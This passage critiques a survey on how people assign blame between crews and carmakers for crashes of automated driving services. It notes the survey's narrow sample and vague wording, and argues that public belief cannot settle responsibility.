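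The survey was limited to one station, and only one respondent had used a highly automated driving service. The questions didn't describe a particular crash or say whether the crew could have prevented it, which is probably the most important fact in deciding whether to blame them. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi also asked about "operational responsibility" without defining it, so some respondents may have named the party in charge of the vehicle rather than the party at fault.

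Even a large and careful survey couldn't settle who deserves the blame. It would show what people believe, and they can be wrong about how much an operator could see or do. Their beliefs still matter in practice, because jurors bring them to court and companies can take advantage of them. But if public opinion decided who was responsible, a carmaker could reduce its responsibility with a successful advertising campaign about attentive drivers, without changing the car.
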